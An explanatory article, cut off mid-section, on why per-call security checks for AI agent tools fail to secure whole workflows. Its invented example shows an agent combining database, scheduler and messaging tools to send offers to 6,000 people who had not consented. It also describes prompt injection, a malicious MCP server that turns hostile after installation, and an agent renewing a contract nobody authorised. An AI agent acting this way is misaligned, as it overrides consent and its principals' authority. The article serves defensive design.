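# Why secure tools do not make a secure workflow: AI agents that combine permitted database, messaging and scheduling tools into harmful sequences

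## What is an AI agent's tool, and how is each call checked?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model decides at run time which actions to take towards a goal. A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so it needs tools to read a database or send an email. Tools are functions, provided by the system's builders, that read or change something outside the model. A tool call is one use of a tool with particular arguments. A workflow is the whole sequence of calls that an agent makes in pursuit of a task, including the data that passes between them. The deployer is the organisation that gives the agent its task, tools and data, and puts it to use.

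Agents sort support tickets, process invoices and repair software, and these jobs usually take many tool calls. Much of the established security practice deals with those calls one at a time. This practice is sound, but an agent can pass every check and still combine its database, messaging and scheduling tools to do something harmful, such as sending a mailing that no recipient agreed to receive.

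### The loop between model and software

The deployer's application runs the tools, not the model. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, describes the procedure in five steps. The application sends the model a request and a list of tools, giving each tool's name, description and schema, which formally specifies its arguments and their types. To call a tool, the model replies with the tool's name, the arguments and an identifying number. The application then runs the function and sends the result back under the same number, and the model either writes its final answer or makes further calls. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model returns a call to a weather tool with "Paris" as the argument, the application fetches a temperature of 25 degrees, and the model reports it in a sentence. By default, the model determines which tools to call and how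 many times.

*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of agent designs, formalizes the loop. At step t, the system collects an observation oₜ from its environment and retrieves relevant memory mₜ. The model π proposes an action aₜ drawn from π(· | oₜ, mₜ). A validation step, Validate(V, aₜ), applies a set of validators V to the proposal. The software then executes the validated call, which changes both the environment and the memory for step t + 1. The model's input therefore includes memory of earlier steps, but the validation step, as Xu writes it, takes only the validators and the current proposal. A designer could give the validators memory too, but most of the standard checks follow Xu's pattern.

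Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common message format that the AI developer Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A server offers tools, and a client on the agent's side calls them. The tools section of the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled". Under an earlier version, Model Context Protocol (2025), servers must validate all inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls, and clients should keep a log. These duties fall to whoever writes the server or client, and the protocol cannot enforce them. The US National Security Agency devotes much of its security report, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), to this weakness.

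### Five checks on one call

Suppose that a retailer's support agent has to find out which customers are waiting for a late parcel. The deployer's software might hold the call as a record like this one, made up for illustration:

```
time           2026-11-12 10:42:07
agent          support-assistant
on behalf of   employee 3318 (role: customer support)
call ID        c-0417
tool           query_customers
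arguments      fields: name, email, order_status
               filter: order_status = "delayed"
               limit:  200
```

The model chose the tool and the arguments. The surrounding software supplied the time and the two identities, so nothing the model writes can change who the caller is.

The first step is to check the caller's identity. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends that Amazon's cloud customers route all calls through a gateway that accepts only callers with a valid access token from a known identity provider. Each call should also carry the employee's identity. Otherwise it runs with the agent's own permissions, and an employee could use the agent to reach records that the employee may not open directly. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber agencies from five countries,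 recommends verifying identity and authorisation again for each request. In its example, the deployer of a support agent adds a third-party scheduling component and gives that component broad access at start-up. An attacker who takes over the component can then reach account-management functions, because the agent still relies on the old "allow" decision.

Once the gateway has identified the caller, it checks whether that caller may use `query_customers`. AWS advises a default-deny policy, under which a call fails if no rule permits it or if any rule forbids it. Rules can refer to the employee's role, the call's arguments and the time of day. One of AWS's examples lets clinicians reschedule appointments only for patients in their own panel. This check has to run outside the model, because cleverly worded text can get the model to ignore an instruction such as "do not use this tool".

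The next check is on the call's arguments. For this call, the schema might list the permitted fields and require `limit` to be a whole number from 1 to 500. A request for a field outside the list, such as a card number, would fail, and so would a limit of "all". OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes the model's calls conform to the schema. A value can still have the right type and be wrong, so the NSA wants validation to cover expected ranges, missing fields, excessive sizes and the context in which the tool will process the data. The NSA describes open-source MCP agents that executed unsanitised arguments, which let attackers run arbitrary commands through a legitimate interface. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* calls it a common mistake to validate what users type but trust what the model generates.

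The ceiling of 500 rows limits the volume of a single query. It is weak by itself, since a hundred queries of 500 rows would fetch 50,000 records. A rate limit prevents this by capping the number of calls in a given period. Unlike the checks on identity, permission and arguments, it needs some record of earlier calls, but that record is typically just a count, so reading two hundred delayed orders counts the same as reading two hundred home addresses. AWS complains that deployers treat rate limits as a way to control cost, when the limits also contain an agent stuck in a runaway loop.

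Logging a call does not block it, but helps investigators reconstruct later what happened. The NSA asks for logs to include the exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a cryptographic hash of the result, which is a short fingerprint that reveals later tampering. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) has a longer minimum list that includes the task, the destination of the action, any approvals and the effect. People or software can use such a log to judge a whole workflow if they read the entries together.

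The query for delayed orders passes all of these checks. AWS also requires a person to approve calls that alter records, send emails or move money before they run.

### Least privilege and vetting

Deployers can also limit an agent's access before it makes any call. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent should have only the access its task requires, and only for as long as it needs it. The Australian Signals Directorate gives two examples of violations: a calendar bot that can read all meetings instead of just the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. It also describes a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, whose permissions the organisation reviewed only at deployment. An attacker who compromises one low-risk tool in that agent's workflow gains all of the agent's access, and can alter contracts and approve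 payments while the logs look legitimate.

Least privilege reduces the damage that a single compromised or mistaken agent can do, but how much depends on the task. A support agent that handles late parcels needs to read customers' names and email addresses and to message those customers, so least privilege still leaves it with both permissions.

AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments* describes how to vet a tool. Reviewers scan the tool's specification for security faults, assess the permissions it requests, map where its data goes and confirm that its authentication works. An approved tool then enters a registry with its version, the sensitivity of the data it handles, and the review's date and expiry date. The registry has to control which tools agents can reach, which a list in a document does not do. In AWS's own product, connecting a tool to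 the gateway makes it immediately available to any agent that reaches the gateway, unless the deployer adds a policy that restricts it.

The recorded version matters because tools change after approval. The NSA reports a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious MCP server to an agent that also had a trusted WhatsApp tool. The server presented a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a malicious one after its second use, and the agent's client then exposed the user's messages. Ordinary updates can have a similar effect, as when a read-only connector gains write access. Locking a tool to its approved version and reviewing each change deals with both cases, but not with what two approved tools can do together, which a review of one tool at a time can easily miss.

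### Tool-level and workflow-level security

These controls block many harmful calls. If an agent follows instructions hidden in an incoming email, an attack known as prompt injection, it still cannot use the payroll tool unless the policy gives it access. The controls also reject malformed arguments and a query for the entire customer table. Because the rules are fixed, a deployer can test them in advance and get the same result each time. When such controls fall short in practice, it is often because nobody installed them. The NSA writes, without giving figures, that many MCP implementations have no authentication and that many either keep no log or record only minimal data. At the lowest of the five levels on AWS's maturity scale, agents have access to every available tool, with no check beyond the model's own reasoning.

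A system has tool-level security when every call comes from an authorised caller, carries valid arguments and goes to a tool that works as specified. It has workflow-level security when the whole sequence of calls stays within what the organisation, the law and the affected people permit. Tool-level security does not cover the order of the calls, how each call uses data from the one before, or the purpose the calls serve together. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research in which each call may look harmless although the full sequence is unsafe, and lists combining plausible calls into an unsafe workflow as one way tool use fails. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated.

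Conventional software can have the same problem. A programmer could write a program that reads customer records and sends an improper mailing, with every database query and every email passing its checks. But every branch the program can take is written in its source code, so a reviewer could read the code before it runs, see that the query's output feeds the mailer, and object.

A deployer can review an agent's tools, instructions and permissions in advance, but not its exact sequence of calls, because the model chooses each call during the run based on the results so far. The number of possible sequences grows quickly. OpenAI suggests offering a model fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn, and 20 tools allow 3.2 million different sequences of five calls (20⁵), before counting differences in arguments. One good test run is not enough to check the agent, because the same prompt can produce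 different actions the next time. Deployers can restrict the model by forcing it to call a particular function or by defining the permitted flow of steps in advance. The more they do so, the more the agent resembles a conventional program, which is easier to review but cannot handle situations its designers did not foresee.

OpenAI illustrates the difference with an agent that processes approved invoices. The agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, which would stop invoice processing. Conventional software would halt because a renewal falls outside its rules, and an employee would recognise a new commitment and refer it to someone more senior. The agent may infer that renewing the subscription supports its task, and attempt the payment. The vendor may be approved and the amount within the limit, so the checks on the payment call can all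 pass even though nobody authorised the agent to sign a renewal contract.

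## How can three permitted tools produce a harmful mailing?

In this invented example, a firm sells yearly service plans for household appliances and has 10,000 customer records. On its sign-up form, the firm promises to use a customer's email address for orders, deliveries and engineers' visits, and to send offers only to people who tick a box, which 2,500 customers have done. Because customers kept missing notices of visits, the firm also started recording the hour at which each customer usually opens the firm's emails, and it now has an hour on file for 8,000 of them.

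A sales employee tells an agent to get more responses to this month's renewal offer. The agent makes 16 database queries of 500 rows each and obtains 8,000 contacts, along with the hour when each person is most likely to look at a message. It then schedules one message to each person at that hour, using a template the firm has approved. Only 2,000 of these people had consented to offers, so the other 6,000 receive a mailing they never agreed to. Nobody attacked the agent or told it to ignore the consent box, but the employee did not mention consent.

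### Three tools, 16,016 calls

The agent's tools are a database query, a scheduler that runs another tool at a set time, and a message sender. The calls might look like this:

```
query_customers     (16 calls by the agent)
  fields:    customer_id, email, usual_open_hour
  filter:    usual_open_hour is not empty
  limit:     500
  offset:    0, then 500, 1000 ... 7500

schedule_task       (8,000 calls by the agent)
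  run_at:    2026-11-16 21:00
  tool:      send_message
  customer:  20417
  template:  renewal-offer-04

send_message        (8,000 calls by the scheduler)
  customer:  20417
  template:  renewal-offer-04
```

The gateway accepts each query because a known agent is acting for a known employee, and the sales role may read customer records. The three fields are on the permitted list, and 500 rows is the most the schema allows. Sixteen queries would also stay under a rate limit of, say, 20 an hour. An analyst might make the same 16 calls to chart whether customers of some email providers read the firm's messages later than others. The provider's name is part of the address, so the chart would need the same fields from the same 8,000 rows.

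The scheduler checks who is making the request, whether the time is in the future and whether the tool to be run is on a permitted list. The call for customer 20417 at 21:00 passes all three checks. A reminder that an engineer is coming the next morning would pass them at the same hour, and only the template's name would differ.

At the scheduled time, the message tool confirms that the customer exists, the address is valid and the template is approved. A sales manager has read the template, which includes the firm's postal address and an unsubscribe link. The firm counts this review as the human approval that AWS calls for on outgoing email, because no manager could read 8,000 copies. A delivery notice passes the same checks, and so does a renewal offer sent to one of the 2,000 customers who ticked the box. The call that sends that offer differs from an improper one only in the customer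 number.

Even a cap on outgoing messages may not stop the mailing. If the agent times 8,000 messages individually over 16 waking hours, it sends an average of 500 an hour, which can keep it under an hourly cap that one large batch would exceed.

Researchers already build agents for this kind of work. *Agentic Personalisation of Cross-Channel Marketing Experiences* (2025) has agents decide what an app sends, to whom, through which channel and when, and includes subscription renewals among the events to aim for. In one task of *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that work with customer databases, a marketing employee asks the agent to find the campaign with the best click-through rate (the share of recipients who clicked) and relaunch it to the most engaged customers. Before the agent can create the campaign, a policy gate rejects unknown users, campaigns that belong to someone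 else, and requests that lack a name, a description, dates or a choice of audience. It does not check whether the recipients have consented. The benchmark is meant for testing agents, but a designer who copied this gate for a real business would let the constructed mailing through.

### What no single call contains

The mailing respects consent only if everyone the agent wrote to had agreed to receive offers.

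| | Usual hour on file | No hour on file | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consented to offers | 2,000 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Did not consent | 6,000 | 1,500 | 7,500 |
| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The agent messaged every customer with a usual hour on file, but the firm had permission to message only those who had consented to offers. The 500 people who had consented but had no hour on file received nothing. One recipient in four had consented, the same share as among all customers, as expected if consent played no part in the selection. A message tool could check each customer's consent before sending, which would catch this fault but not the others.

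Another fault is that the agent used the opening hours to sell, when the firm had collected them so that people would be at home when the engineer came. Neither the query nor the send call shows this change of purpose. The query returns the same rows whatever the agent does with them next, and the send call no longer has the hour among its arguments.

*ToolGuardian* (2026), which proposes a security system for agents, describes a similar case. It combines a tool that queries a database with one that updates projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each tool passes vetting because it does not both read sensitive data and communicate with the outside. Each call also fits its task. The system denies the workflow only when the calls are combined in that order, because together they carry sensitive records to an external service. The constructed mailing is harder to catch in one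 respect, because it leaks nothing. Each customer receives a message from a firm that already had the address, so a rule against sending customer data to outsiders would not apply.

Checks on single tool calls also miss how often each person is contacted. The agent sends each person one message, but if the response is disappointing, the employee may ask for another mailing the next week, and the second 8,000 messages would pass the same checks as the first. Vekaria, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem*, measured how often people can be contacted when many sellers hold their details. They filled in forms on 105 American websites offering health-insurance quotes, using a different invented person for each site, and monitored the phones and inboxes for 60 days. Each call, taken alone, was a salesperson phoning someone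 who had asked for a quote, but the 105 invented people received 6,819 calls in total. One of them received 593, and a single caller could account for as many as 150 redials.

The send time in a single call is also weak evidence of harm, because many ordinary messages go out at 21:00. Someone would have to compare the query results with the schedule to notice that the send times of all 8,000 messages match their recipients' habits.

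### How much the hour matters

Choosing a separate sending time for each recipient is a standard feature of marketing software. Optimizely's *Introduction to send time optimization* describes a product that detects when people check their inboxes, which the company claims can raise the open rate by up to 25 percent. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) recommends choosing the time with contextual bandits, which are learning programs that try different options, record the responses and gradually favour whatever works for each kind of person.

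The best hour to send a mailing differs between datasets. Sender, an email-marketing company, compares two large collections of campaigns. Clicks peak between 8 and 9 in the evening in one, and between 7 and 8 in the morning in the other. The audiences probably differ, which is an argument for choosing the sending time for each person.

*An RNN-Survival Model to Decide Email Send Times* (2020) measures how choosing send times for each customer affects email opens. Its model ranks time slots by how likely the customer is to open an email soon after it arrives. Customers opened 19.24% of the marketing emails sent in their ten best slots and 16.48% of those sent in ten random slots, a relative gain of about a sixth. The worst slots were mostly between midnight and 5 a.m., when opens fell sharply. Random selection includes those hours, so part of the gain comes from avoiding the middle of the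 night, which most firms do anyway.

If the same rates held in the constructed example, sending the offer at random times would produce 412 opens from the 2,500 customers who had consented, or about 1,318 from all 8,000 contacts. Choosing the best slots for all 8,000 would raise the total to about 1,539. Ignoring consent would add about 906 opens and good timing another 221, so an agent that counts responses would gain about four times as much from the wider audience as from better timing. If the employee measures the response as a percentage, only better timing helps. The choice of measure therefore affects which of the two an agent is likely to pursue.

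People who open an email may not buy anything, and the evidence on purchases concerns a different kind of timing. *Estimating the Effect of Timing on Coupon Effectiveness* (2026) compares new users who received a coupon with a control group, and finds that the delay between registration and coupon affects how much the coupon raises the odds of buying. The researchers wanted further trials to measure what immediate delivery would be worth to the business. It is therefore uncertain how many more people would renew a service plan because the offer came at the hour they usually read email, and the effect may well be small. The hour matters more in law, because the firm has to record when people read their email to know it.

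### The firm's promise and European law

The simplest way to judge the mailing is against the firm's own promise to send offers only to people who ticked the box. Of the 8,000 messages, 6,000 break that promise. Whether they are also unlawful depends on the country, the channel and the wording of the sign-up form.

Under the purpose limitation principle in Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. Article 6(4) lists factors for deciding whether a new purpose is compatible, including how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which the data was collected, and the consequences for the people concerned. The firm could argue that a renewal offer is closely linked to a plan the customer already holds. But it had told customers that they would hear only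 about orders, deliveries and visits unless they ticked the box, and it had noted their reading hours to prevent missed appointments. It would struggle to call the new use compatible after setting those expectations.

Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object at any time to the use of their data for direct marketing, including profiling for that purpose. The organisation must then stop, and it cannot argue that its own interests outweigh the person's, as it can with some other objections. This right also protects the 2,000 customers who consented. If one of them objects on Monday morning, the message that the agent scheduled on Friday for Monday evening must not go out, even though it was permitted when scheduled.

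A separate law covers the sending of marketing messages, the European Union's *Directive on privacy and electronic communications* (2002), usually known as the ePrivacy Directive. Its *Article 13 Unsolicited communications* permits direct marketing by electronic mail, which includes text messages, only to people who have given prior consent. Member states write this rule into their own laws. The article makes an exception for existing customers, which applies if

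- the firm obtained the address from the customer in the context of a sale;
- the same firm uses it to market its own similar products or services;
- the customer had a clear, free and easy opportunity to object when the firm collected the address, and did not refuse;
- every message offers that opportunity again.

The renewal offer meets most of these conditions. The recipients are customers, the product is the plan they already have, and the template has an unsubscribe link. But the firm's sign-up form stated that an empty box meant no offers so, on a natural reading, the 6,000 had refused. If the form had instead announced offers about service plans, with a box to tick for people who did not want them, and the 6,000 had left that box empty, the firm could have relied on the exception to send them the offer without consent. The agent would have run the same 16 queries and sent the same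 8,000 messages in either case. Whether the mailing was lawful depends on one sentence on a form that the agent never read.

The exception can also cover people who have only opened a free account. In November 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Inteligo Media* (2025) on a Romanian online platform that emailed a daily newsletter to such people. According to Zervos's *ECJ* (2025), the Romanian regulator alleged that the platform had used the addresses for a purpose other than the original one, and fined it about €9,000. The court held that registering for a free account can count as the context of a sale, so such a newsletter may fall under the exception. Where it does, the sender needs no separate legal basis under the GDPR, according to *Consent required?*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields. The judgment therefore weakens an objection to the mailing based only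 on the change of purpose, provided that the firm sending it has met the conditions for existing customers.

The judgment does not settle whether the firm may schedule emails by tracking when its customers open them. Firms commonly do this tracking with pixels, tiny images stored on the sender's server. When a recipient opens the message, the email program fetches the image, and the sender can see from the request who opened it and when. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, takes the view in its *Recommendation on Tracking Pixels in Emails* (2026) that senders need recipients' consent before using open rates to optimise their campaigns. It exempts a few uses, such as finding inactive addresses to write to them less or not at all. In those cases, the sender should in principle keep only the date of the last opening, without the time, and overwrite it at each new one. A French firm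 relying on this exemption would therefore not have the data to fill a `usual_open_hour` column. Italy's regulator also requires consent for tracking pixels, with limited exceptions, under April 2026 guidelines summarised in Digital Watch's *Italy issues guidelines requiring consent for email tracking pixels*. The CNIL's recommendation is not binding in itself, but it makes it plausible that a firm may be free to send an offer without consent and still need consent to use opening times to schedule it.

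An agent can come under different rules without any change in its tools. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents by what they do and lists the laws that apply to each kind. A customer-service agent that looks up orders, answers queries and schedules callbacks comes under the GDPR and the transparency rules of the EU's AI Act. A sales agent also uses a customer database, an email system and a calendar, but the paper adds the ePrivacy Directive for this kind of agent and flags profiling as a concern. If the firm's agent sends visit reminders in the morning and renewal offers in the afternoon, it belongs to both categories.

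### The same mailing in the United States

American law is much more permissive about email. According to a guide from the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, the CAN-SPAM Act lets a business send marketing emails without consent, even to people who signed up for something else. The business must give truthful sender details and subject lines, identify the message as an advertisement, include a postal address and a way to opt out, and honour an opt-out within ten business days. Each email that breaks these rules can bring a penalty of up to $53,088. A firm whose customers all live in Chicago could send the renewal offer to all 8,000 contacts except those who had already unsubscribed, as long as the template met these requirements. If the customers lived in Lyon and had used the same sign-up form, the 6,000 emails to people who had not consented would be unlawful.

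The firm's promise can still create legal problems in Chicago, because the FTC has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive practices under a different statute. The clearest lawful version of the mailing is therefore one sent by a firm that never promised to wait for people to tick a consent box.

The firm also could not avoid the rules by presenting the offer as account information. CAN-SPAM exempts "transactional" messages, such as a notice that the terms of a subscription have changed, from most of its provisions, but the FTC reads that category narrowly. A mixed message is commercial if the subject line would lead a reasonable reader to expect an advertisement, or if the account information does not come mainly at the beginning. In the FTC's example, an email with the subject "Your Account Statement" opens with special offers and mentions the customer's order only at the end,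 so it is most likely commercial. A notice that a plan ends on 30 November could also count as commercial if it opened with a discount.

An opt-out system also leaves the work to the recipient. Vekaria and colleagues tested opting out by randomly dividing a new set of 105 invented people into three groups. One group opted out by phone and joined the national Do Not Call Registry, another used unsubscribe links and email requests, and a control group did nothing. Opting out significantly reduced the contacts, but no method stopped them completely, and marketing often resumed from new numbers or domains. A single firm that writes to its own customers from one system should find it much easier to honour a refusal than many buyers who share a person's details.

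Text messages face stricter rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), automated marketing texts to mobile phones are generally illegal without the recipient's prior written consent, while informational texts, such as a pharmacy's reminder that a prescription is ready, need only oral consent. The written-consent rule applies to texts sent with an autodialer, which is equipment that can store or produce numbers using a random or sequential number generator. An agent that texts a list of existing customers may not count as one.

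The Do Not Call rules would still apply. The FCC, the US communications regulator, requires prior express permission for a marketing text to a mobile number on the Do Not Call registry. The Congressional Research Service notes an exemption for callers with an established business relationship, which would cover many of the firm's customers. It also says telemarketing is usually legal only from 8 a.m. to 9 p.m. local time. The FCC treats texts as a type of call. If those hours apply to texts, the firm could lawfully email the offer at 10 p.m. to a customer who usually reads messages then, but could not text it.

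Whether texts count as calls now depends partly on the state. In 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that courts need not follow the FCC's interpretations of the main statute on telemarketing calls. WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a federal appeals court decided texts are not "telephone calls" under the provision that lets people sue over breaches of the Do Not Call rules. The decision binds courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and leaves other parts of the statute and the states' own telemarketing laws in place. Elsewhere, recipients may still be able to claim up to $500 per violation.

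Even where such a suit is possible, the person must have received more than one offending call within 12 months by or on behalf of the same entity. One text to each customer would not meet that condition on its own, but repeating the mailing could. Messages sent for the firm by other departments and hired marketers also count, so the agent's first text to a customer may be the firm's second, and the arguments in the agent's tool call would not show this.

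## Why does the security of each tool not carry over to the whole?

The mailing gets through because the gateway checks each call separately. Writing the checks more carefully would not solve the problem, as a short proof shows.

### A check without memory

A stateless check uses only the current call and keeps no record of earlier ones. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes many authorisation policies in use today as stateless because they depend only on information that arrives with the request, such as the caller, action, resource and resource attributes. Such a check always gives the same verdict on a given call, so it amounts to a fixed set of allowed calls. It permits a workflow whenever, and only if, every call is in that set, regardless of the order of the calls or how often they repeat.

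If every call in a bad workflow also occurs in some good workflow that the deployer must allow, then the set of permitted calls has to include all of them, and the bad workflow passes too. Removing one of those calls would stop the bad workflow but also break a good one.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, prove a version of this result, which they call standard. In their example, an agent diagnosing a failed software release is allowed to select an unreviewed version, record a review, and route customers' traffic to the selected version. Doing all three in that order is safe. Skipping the review sends customers to unreviewed code, even though the routing call is identical in both cases.

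Whether a call should be allowed can also depend on what an earlier call returned. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider a user who asks an agent to refund the person who sent money last week. A list of allowed tools has to include those for reading transactions and sending money, so it lets the agent send any amount to any account. Restricting the arguments in advance does not help, because nobody knows the right recipient until the agent has read the transactions, so a fixed set would have to include every account.

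The proof covers only some of the mailing's faults. If the deployer's software labels each call with the customer's current consent status, a stateless check can block all 6,000 improper offers, because no good workflow contains an offer marked "no consent".

The misuse of the opening hours is different. An agent that prepares notices of engineers' visits may legitimately need the same 16 queries. Suppose the firm also lets agents send an offer at random times over the day, so that replies do not swamp its phone lines. A random schedule can give any customer any hour, so any call that schedules an offer for a consenting customer's usual reading time could also be part of a permitted random schedule. A stateless check that allows the visit notices and the random schedules must therefore also allow a mailing timed by the customers' habits.

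The proof also covers repeated mailings, since a fixed set that allows one mailing also allows fifty. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* describes the same weakness in money transfers, where a stateless policy can cap the current transfer but cannot track earlier ones.

### Capabilities that add up

The proof shows what a certain kind of check cannot do, but it does not identify which tools are dangerous together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) provides a way to calculate this. Its model represents each capability of a system as a point and draws an arrow from any set of capabilities that jointly produce another. The arrow applies only when every capability in the set is present. This structure is called a directed hypergraph because one arrow can start from several points.

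The closure of a set of capabilities is everything that the rules can eventually produce from it. If A is the starting set and each rule leads from preconditions S to results T, the calculation runs as follows:

```
C₀   = A
Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ plus the results T of every rule whose preconditions S all lie in Cᵢ
```

The process stops when a round adds nothing new, so it takes at most as many rounds as there are points. In Spera's example of a travel agent, the system starts out able to parse a request and look up the traveller's profile. After five rounds it has all 12 capabilities in the model, the last of which is selling flight, hotel and insurance as a discounted bundle.

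For the constructed mailing, three rules are enough:

```
database                      →  contact list, opening hours
messaging + scheduling        →  delayed messages
contact list + opening hours
  + delayed messages          →  individually timed mailing
```

The deployer marks the individually timed mailing as forbidden and computes the closure for each choice of tools.

| Tools at the start | Round 1 adds | Round 2 adds |
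|---|---|---|
| Database, messaging | Contact list, opening hours | Nothing |
| Database, scheduling | Contact list, opening hours | Nothing |
| Messaging, scheduling | Delayed messages | Nothing |
| All three | Contact list, opening hours, delayed messages | Individually timed mailing |

Spera calls a set of capabilities safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. The main theorem states that joining two safe sets can give an unsafe one. Its proof needs only two capabilities, one forbidden result and one rule that requires both capabilities. In the mailing example, the database is safe by itself and so is each pair of tools, but joining the database with messaging and scheduling makes the forbidden mailing reachable.

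Sets of capabilities that are each safe cannot become harmful when combined if every rule has a single precondition. Anything the system reaches can then be traced back through a chain of rules to one starting capability, and whoever approved the set containing that capability would already have found the harm. Separate approval becomes unreliable only when a harmful result needs several capabilities at once.

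Better component design can sometimes fix the problem, though Spera concludes that it cannot. If the firm replaced its scheduler with one that sends every offer at noon, the rule that produces the timed mailing would no longer hold. But a reviewer who examines only the scheduler has no reason to ask for that change.

### How hard the calculation is

The closure is quick to compute. Spera's algorithm gives each rule a counter of missing preconditions, lowers the counter whenever a precondition appears, and fires the rule when the counter reaches zero. With n capabilities, m rules and at most k preconditions per rule, this takes time proportional to n + mk. A deployer could run it every time someone adds a tool.

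Spera also studies minimal unsafe sets, meaning unsafe sets that become safe if any one member is removed. The three tools in the mailing form such a set. According to Spera, deciding whether a given set is minimal and unsafe is coNP-complete, which would rule out a fast general method unless P = NP. This claim is wrong as stated, because one can check a set quickly by computing the closure of the whole set, then computing it again with each member left out in turn. This takes four runs for the mailing and 51 for a set of 50 capabilities. Spera's proof relies on another problem being hard, but the same kind of test solves that problem quickly too.

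The number of minimal unsafe sets can still be enormous. Suppose a harm needs ten ingredients, and each ingredient has its own two tools, either of which can supply it. These 20 tools contain 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal unsafe sets, and 60 tools with 30 such ingredients contain more than a billion. Spera proposes listing all the minimal unsafe sets once and comparing each new group of agents with the list. A deployer could use the list to see which tools to keep apart, but a single run of the closure is enough to determine whether a particular group is safe.

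Spera also wrongly claims to prove that a new capability adds less to the closure the more capabilities a system already has. In the three-point example behind the main theorem, the second capability adds one point, itself, if the system starts with nothing. If the system already has the first capability, the second adds two points, itself and the forbidden result. The main theorem still holds despite these errors, and anyone can check its proof by hand.

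### Reachable harm and actual harm

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. The closure works like a long-established form of logical inference, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine small privileges into larger ones. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), Spera's follow-up paper, shows that the calculation is equivalent to running a program in a simple form of Datalog, a language for querying databases. Existing techniques can therefore update the result when a rule changes and trace a warning back to the tools that caused it. Spera also has a provisional patent on using the closure to verify AI systems, which makes independent evidence of the method's practical value more important.

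A more serious limit is that the closure shows only what a system could do. An agent that sends visit notices at convenient times needs the database, the scheduler and the message tool, just like the agent that sends the mailing. The model marks both as unsafe, even if the first never sends an offer. A deployer who banned every set it marks as unsafe would lose the visit notices, which are the reason the firm collected the hours.

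In this model, a deployer also cannot make an unsafe set of capabilities safe by adding a safeguard. More capabilities can only enlarge the closure, so a tool that records a manager's approval would leave the timed mailing reachable. In Zhu and Wang's software release, by contrast, recording a review makes the later routing call acceptable. The closure does not record the order of events, so it cannot express a rule such as "only after review".

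The result also depends on someone writing down the right rules. The table treats the database and the message tool as a safe pair because the agent has no scheduler, but an agent that can keep running all day could wait until nine in the evening and send the message itself. The closure would not show that this pair is unsafe until someone added a rule for waiting. The choice of forbidden result matters too. If the deployer forbade all offers to people who had not consented, the database and the message tool would be enough to produce one.

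### Three tools with no common zone

The restrictions on different tools can also conflict. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that merges the policies of all the tools in a session, and gives an example with three network zones. One tool may run in zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C. Every pair of tools has a zone in common, but no zone is open to all three.

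In the firm's case, the database might be allowed on the office network and in the firm's cloud, the scheduler in the cloud and at an outside provider, and the message tool on the office network and at the provider. A reviewer who tested the tools two at a time would find a permitted place for each pair. But no place allows all three, so an agent that had to run them all in one place would break at least one tool's rule.

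Checking triples as well would not be enough. If there are 20 zones and 20 tools, and each tool is barred from a different zone, any 19 of the tools still share a zone, but all 20 share none. Testing every possible group would take more than a million checks. A reviewer who knows which tools the agent will use together needs only one check, of that full set.

Most conflicts in the scheme are easier to find. Its rule against confidential data in a session with an outbound tool has two conditions, so any set of tools that breaks the rule contains a pair, or a single tool, that already breaks it. Schneider and colleagues describe zones as the only part of the scheme where every pair of tools can pass while all three together fail. But another rule appears to allow the same thing in the more lenient of the scheme's two modes. That rule rejects a set of tools if the data is above the lowest level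 of sensitivity, some tool can send data outside, and some policy sets a boundary control to "deny". Three different tools can each supply one of these conditions, just as three tools together produce the timed mailing.

### Secure programs that leak together

Computer scientists faced this problem long before language models, when they tried to build systems that handle both secret and public information. They wanted to approve each program separately and then connect them without further proof. In *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988), Daryl McCullough examined whether this was possible.

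Noninterference means that secret inputs make no difference to what public users see. If a system's inputs fully determine its outputs, one can test for noninterference by deleting all the secret inputs and checking that the public outputs stay the same. Many real systems also depend on chance or timing, so researchers developed a broader condition called deducibility security, which requires that a public user's observations never rule out any possible sequence of secret inputs. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) explains that two programs can each meet this condition and still form an insecure system when connected.

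*Lecture 12, April 24* (2026), from a UC Davis computer security course, describes three programs that are each secure by themselves. Hughie reads a secret bit, a 0 or a 1, but produces no output, so it cannot reveal the bit. Louie and Dewey are public programs that receive no input, so they have no secret to reveal.

The programs communicate through buffers, which are small waiting areas for messages. Louie and Dewey each have their own buffer leading to Hughie, with room for one message, and a program that tries to send to a full buffer has to wait. They then run as follows:

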